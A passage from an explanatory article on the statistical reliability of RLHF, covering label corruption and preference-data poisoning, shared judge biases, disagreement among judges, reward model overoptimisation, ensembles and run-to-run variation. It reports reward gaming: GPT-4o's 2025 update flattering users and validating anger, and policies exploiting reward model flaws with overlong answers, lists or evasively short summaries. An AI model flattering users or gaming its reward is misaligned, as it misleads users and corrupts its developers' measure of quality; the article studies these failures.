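ignoring logarithms and a factor for lopsided pairs. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. Over a million rounds, 1,000 reversed labels would only double the bound. If the attacker reversed 20% of the labels, the second term would exceed the largest possible regret, and the guarantee would be empty.

The running example shows why some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. An attacker who reverses 200 labels can hide A's lead for about 1,000 rounds. A learner that picks at random during those rounds loses about 425 in reward, or roughly 2 for each reversed label.

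Their algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to labels on pairs for which it has little evidence, where one label would otherwise move the estimate furthest. The Bayesian update in the earlier section on step sizes does the opposite, taking its largest steps when it has the least evidence. Large early steps are right if the judges are honest, but such steps also give an attacker the most influence.

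Experiments suggest that corrupting a small share of the data can be enough for an attack to succeed. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports that corrupting 0.5% of the preference data could produce harmful behaviour in models trained with DPO, while attacks on PPO-based methods needed at least 4%. Randomly flipping 0.5% of the preferences would have an almost undetectable effect in any of the experiments above, so average accuracy under random noise is a poor measure of security against deliberate attacks.

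### A bias that everyone shares

Averaging removes errors only if they point in different directions. If most judges make the same error, more data make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose A is better than B by 0.85, but B flatters the reader, which adds 1.2 to its appeal. People then choose B 59% of the time. With 100 labels, the majority favours B about 95% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost always does.

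OpenAI described a real case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Other changes involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination might have caused the problem. It published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

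Adding a useful signal to a reward can do harm. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.85 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one 1.2 higher. If training adds the ratings to the main reward with weight w, the flattering answer gets the higher total once w exceeds about 0.71. Below that weight the ratings might only help, so a developer who raised w gradually would see little warning in how these two answers rank.

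Testing on more users wouldn't necessarily have caught the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. A trial that measures whether users like the answers has the same bias as the ratings. Finding that bias requires a different kind of test, such as checking whether the model agrees with claims known to be false.

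### When people really disagree

Some labels conflict because people want different things. In the running example, everyone might choose A 70% of the time, or 70% of people might always choose A and the rest always choose B. The reward gap is 0.85 in both cases, so the developer has to ask the same people twice to distinguish them. People would repeat their choice 58% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

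When judges have different preferences, a Bradley-Terry fit averages their choice probabilities and converts the result into a reward gap, which isn't the same as averaging their rewards. Suppose 70% of judges give A a reward 1 higher than B, and the other 30% give B a reward 3 higher than A. B is better on average by 0.2, but A wins 53% of comparisons, so the fit puts A ahead. The logistic function flattens out at large gaps, so strong preferences get too little weight.

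With more than two responses, the result can also depend on which pairs people compare. Suppose 60% of people rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third. If people compare only A and B, the fit puts A ahead. If they compare all three pairs equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the fit puts B ahead even though most people still prefer A to B.

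Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much harm disagreement between judges can do. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the utility difference multiplied by a steepness s. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method learns.

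They prove that no method based on such comparisons can guarantee a distortion much below s/2 when s is large. To see where this figure comes from, let s = 10, and suppose 10% of people get a utility of 1 from B and nothing from A, while the other 90% get 0.022 from A and nothing from B. The small group always chooses B, and the large group chooses A about 55.5% of the time. The votes are tied, so the labels don't show that the average utility is 0.10 for B and only 0.02 for A. A method that picks A achieves a fifth of the possible average utility.

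Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with any other policy's. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about s, twice the limit, even without a KL constraint. With a KL constraint, it can grow exponentially with s or be unbounded, depending on how developers choose the pairs. These are worst cases. The paper's results don't imply that ordinary populations come close to them, but do show that the problem remains even with unlimited honest labels.

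### Is there a trilemma?

*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025), a position paper, claims that no RLHF system can have all three of these properties:

- **Representativeness:** the system reflects the values of a diverse population to within a small error ε.
- **Tractability:** the labels and computing it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.
- **Robustness:** it keeps working, to within a tolerance δ, under hostile changes and shifts in the data.

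The paper's central theorem is that for a global population, with ε at most 0.01 and δ at most 0.001, the number of operations grows at least as fast as 2 to the power m, where m is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context. The paper argues that current systems avoid this growth by giving up representativeness. It estimates that they use 1,000 to 10,000 samples from similar annotators, while global representation would take 10 million to 100 million.

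An exponential bound like this requires people's values to vary almost arbitrarily from one context to another. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion possible contexts, and if each had its own unrelated preferences, a learner would have to study them one by one. But if the reward is a weighted sum of the 30 features, the earlier formula gives a typical error of 0.1 after about 14,000 honest labels. The theorem therefore shows that no guarantee can cover every conceivable population. It is an empirical question whether real values are anywhere near that irregular. The figure for current practice also looks low, since the multi-country dataset of Zhang and colleagues has 233,319 comparisons.

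Representativeness and robustness do conflict, however, whatever the computing costs. Suppose 90% of judges choose A 70% of the time and the other 10% always choose B, so A wins 63% of the labels. The representative answer is 63% if the 10% are a minority with different needs, but the right answer is 70% if they are attackers. The labels are identical in both cases, so any rule that discards the attackers' labels also discards the minority's. To tell the two groups apart, the developer needs more than the labels, such as information about who the judges are and why they chose B.

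## How much do real reward models differ from run to run?

Reward models trained on the same comparisons usually reach almost the same test accuracy, but they often disagree about which new response is best.

Two RLHF runs can differ in the labels people happened to give, the order in which the reward model saw them, the reward model's random initial weights, and the randomness in policy training. The error bounds in earlier sections mainly concern the labels. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and the labels determine a single best fit, that fit doesn't depend on the order of the labels or the initial weights. A neural network can fit the same labels in many ways, so both matter. Most experiments on variation between runs change the order and the initial weights but keep the labels fixed, so they don't measure the variation from labels that the bounds describe.

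### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves towards higher reward model scores. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by picking the best of n responses or with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

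The gold reward rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

- best of n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. With best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. For illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at n of about 150 and would take about 24 million candidates to disappear. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

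One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidate answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado. It scored this answer much higher than "A sponge", while the gold model scored it much lower.

Random errors alone don't explain the fall in true reward. If true rewards and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, responses with higher scores are still better on average. If their variances are also equal, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the score. A fall requires errors that get worse on unusual responses. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which is true in its training data, and then favour absurdly long ones.

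With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on 2,000 comparisons for four passes gave a test loss of 0.684, compared with 0.655 for a single pass over 8,000 comparisons and 0.693 for guessing. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more labels raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the number of labels.

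Aouad and colleagues provide a partial answer. In the simple model behind their √(ln M) curve, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving the policy further stops helping once K reaches about ln(pM), so ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

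Their measured curve starts at 600 comparisons and shows no threshold near 2,000. With noisy labels the fit was weaker, and for the smallest model ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M). The curves also provide little evidence of how much results vary from run to run, because for each model size, all the points share the same starting values and the same order of labels, and each larger dataset contains the smaller ones. An unlucky set of early labels would therefore affect every point. The smallest dataset also allowed only one training update, compared with 500 for the largest, so part of the improvement could come from longer training.

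Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

### Similar accuracy, different choices

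In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same dataset with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same answer to a question about who created Superman. Some of this spread may be harmless, because comparing answers to a prompt doesn't determine the zero point of their scores.

A better test is whether the models pick the same response. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same human labels with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

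The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, had an average test accuracy of 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of these models scored the same set of new summaries, they often gave the highest score to different ones.

| Candidates | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
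| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Many of these disagreements were probably over summaries of similar quality. When a model picked the best of 64 candidate summaries, its own score for that summary was 2.21 higher than for an average one. The gain was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. Most of the improvement therefore held across pretraining runs, but about a quarter of it was specific to one run.

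As training went on, reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries, especially with a weak KL penalty.

### How much ensembles help

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should protect a policy from any one model's errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same labels but with different starting values for the output layer and the data in a different order. A larger reward model provided the labels, and the researchers reversed 25% of them in some experiments.

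They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic. With best-of-n selection, both prevented overoptimisation up to 12,500 candidates, while the plain average still overoptimised on noisy labels. With PPO, the pessimistic ensembles also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

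Coste and colleagues report that, with noisy labels, ensembles improved the final best-of-n gold score by about 75%. This percentage is hard to interpret because rewards have no natural zero. In the same experiment, the ensembles' choices beat those of a single model about 58% of the time, which is a much more modest improvement.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped most when their members came from different pretraining runs. The table shows how a much larger reward model scored a chatbot policy after training with the smallest reward models. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five models.

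| KL penalty weight | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the ensembles made little difference. With a weak penalty, the single model led to a policy with a negative reward, while the ensemble with different pretraining seeds lost only part of its earlier gain. This advantage was smaller with larger reward models. At a penalty weight of 0.025, a single 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.32, and an ensemble of such models with different pretraining seeds scored 2.55.

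Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, so developers have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output heads did about as well as three separate reward models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), another comparison found that ensembles resisted overoptimisation better when each member had its own small set of added weights throughout the network than when members differed only in their last layer. Both designs start from a single pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that this gives less protection than pretraining each member separately.

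An ensemble cannot correct a mistake that all its members make. In the chatbot data, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. After a policy was trained against the pretraining ensemble, about half of its responses contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the original post. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which have fewer places to make an error. In each case, the individual reward models led to similar behaviour, so the problem could not be detected from disagreement between them.

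Coste and colleagues describe overoptimisation as practically eliminated, while Eisenstein and colleagues describe it as only reduced. The second conclusion is better supported because it comes from human labels and from examining the policies' outputs. A gold reward model might also score long answers higher, which would hide the problem.

### Test error doesn't limit the policy's loss

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss hold up equally well under optimisation. But of the five models that Coste and colleagues trained, the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimise in best-of-n selection, while some with lower losses did.

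A reward model can get a nearly perfect test score and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose ordinary responses have a true reward of about 0 and the model scores them correctly, but it gives 1.5 to a rare, strange kind of response whose true reward is −1. If one in 10,000 responses from the reference policy is of this kind, only about one test pair in 5,000 includes one, so a test set of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of containing none.

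If developers then train a policy with a KL weight of 0.1, the optimal policy raises the odds of a strange response by a factor of exp(15), or about 3.3 million. It produces strange responses 99.7% of the time, and its true reward falls by about 1. Picking the best of 16 responses would do far less harm, because only about one prompt in 600 would have a strange response among the 16. The damage depends on how strongly developers optimize against the reward model, which the test error doesn't measure.

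Testing a reward model on the policy trained alongside it can also be misleading. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports that learned rewards failed to train new policies from scratch in experiments in small simulated environments, and recommends testing a reward model by training a fresh policy on it.

### How much policy training adds

Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three responses in which the worst response had the least certain estimate. A policy that ignored this uncertainty did worse than a random choice 39% of the time. This fell to 0.15% when the policy moved less towards responses with uncertain estimates, although the simulation used the exact uncertainty of each estimate.

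They also trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a version whose KL penalty is stronger where the reward models disagree, and repeated this for several language models. The second method consistently gave a smaller spread in true reward. This is unusually good evidence about spread, but a policy that stays closer to its starting point will vary less even if it doesn't make better choices.

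A significance test within one run can miss the variation between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much policies' behaviour depended on their stated reasoning. Three runs that differed only in their random seed gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant by its own test, but one had the opposite sign from the other two. The spread between runs was larger than the difference between the two training objectives in the study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing the starting values and data order produced about twice as much variation as the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions.

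Other experiments found much less variation. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, and the standard deviation over three seeds was at most about 0.5 percentage points for a model with 32 billion parameters and up to 1 point for one with 7 billion. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), three image-generation runs reached a score of 23.56 with a standard deviation of 0.015. But that score came from the reward model used in training, so three policies could exploit the same flaw in it and get nearly identical scores.

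### How many runs does a claim need?

A common rule for comparing the averages of two methods is to run each one 16(σ/Δ)² times, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 100. These figures match the rule if the standard deviation is 5 points.

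A few runs can be enough when results vary less. *SD-Search* (2026) compared two methods for training models to search for information, using five seeds each. Average accuracy was 42.8% and 40.4%, with standard deviations of 0.8 points, so under the rule only about two runs of each are needed. *SD-Search* still advises caution about individual benchmarks, where results vary more.

Claims about rare failures need many more runs. If a method fails in a share f of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

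f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no failures in 5 runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%. It takes 59 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. The table applies the formula to the number of runs in each of these studies, assuming none failed.

| Source | What was repeated | Runs | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
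| *Why2Speak* | Policy training, for each objective | 3 | 63% |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Policy training, for each setting | 3 | 63% |
| *Scalable Ensembling* | Each method | 3 | 63% |
| Coste and colleagues | Reward model training | 5 | 45% |
| *SD-Search* | Training, for each method | 5 | 45% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Reward model training | 10 | 26% |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Reward model training, for each task and size | 25 | 11% |
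| Banerjee and colleagues | Policy training, for each method | 80 | 3.7% |

Three to five runs seem to be common, though these papers aren't a random sample. The 11% figure is too low because the 25 reward models came from only five pretraining runs, so they weren't fully independent.

A small standard deviation across a few runs doesn't rule out a rare bad run. In 99 runs out of 100, the learner described earlier has a regret of 1, and in the remaining run it has a regret of 901. A sample of five runs would leave out the bad run 95% of the time, and its standard deviation would then be zero.

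The runs also have to differ in whatever might cause the failure. Training 300 policies against one reward model can show that policy training rarely fails with that model, but not how often another set of labels would have produced a worse reward model. Coste et al., Eisenstein et al. and Banerjee et al. all kept the labels fixed. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. varied the number of labels, but don't report how much the results differ between separate sets of the same size.

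Such a test would be fairly easy to run when a gold reward model supplies the labels, because each new set takes only computing time. With human judges, 300 separate sets of 2,000 comparisons would require 600,000 labels.
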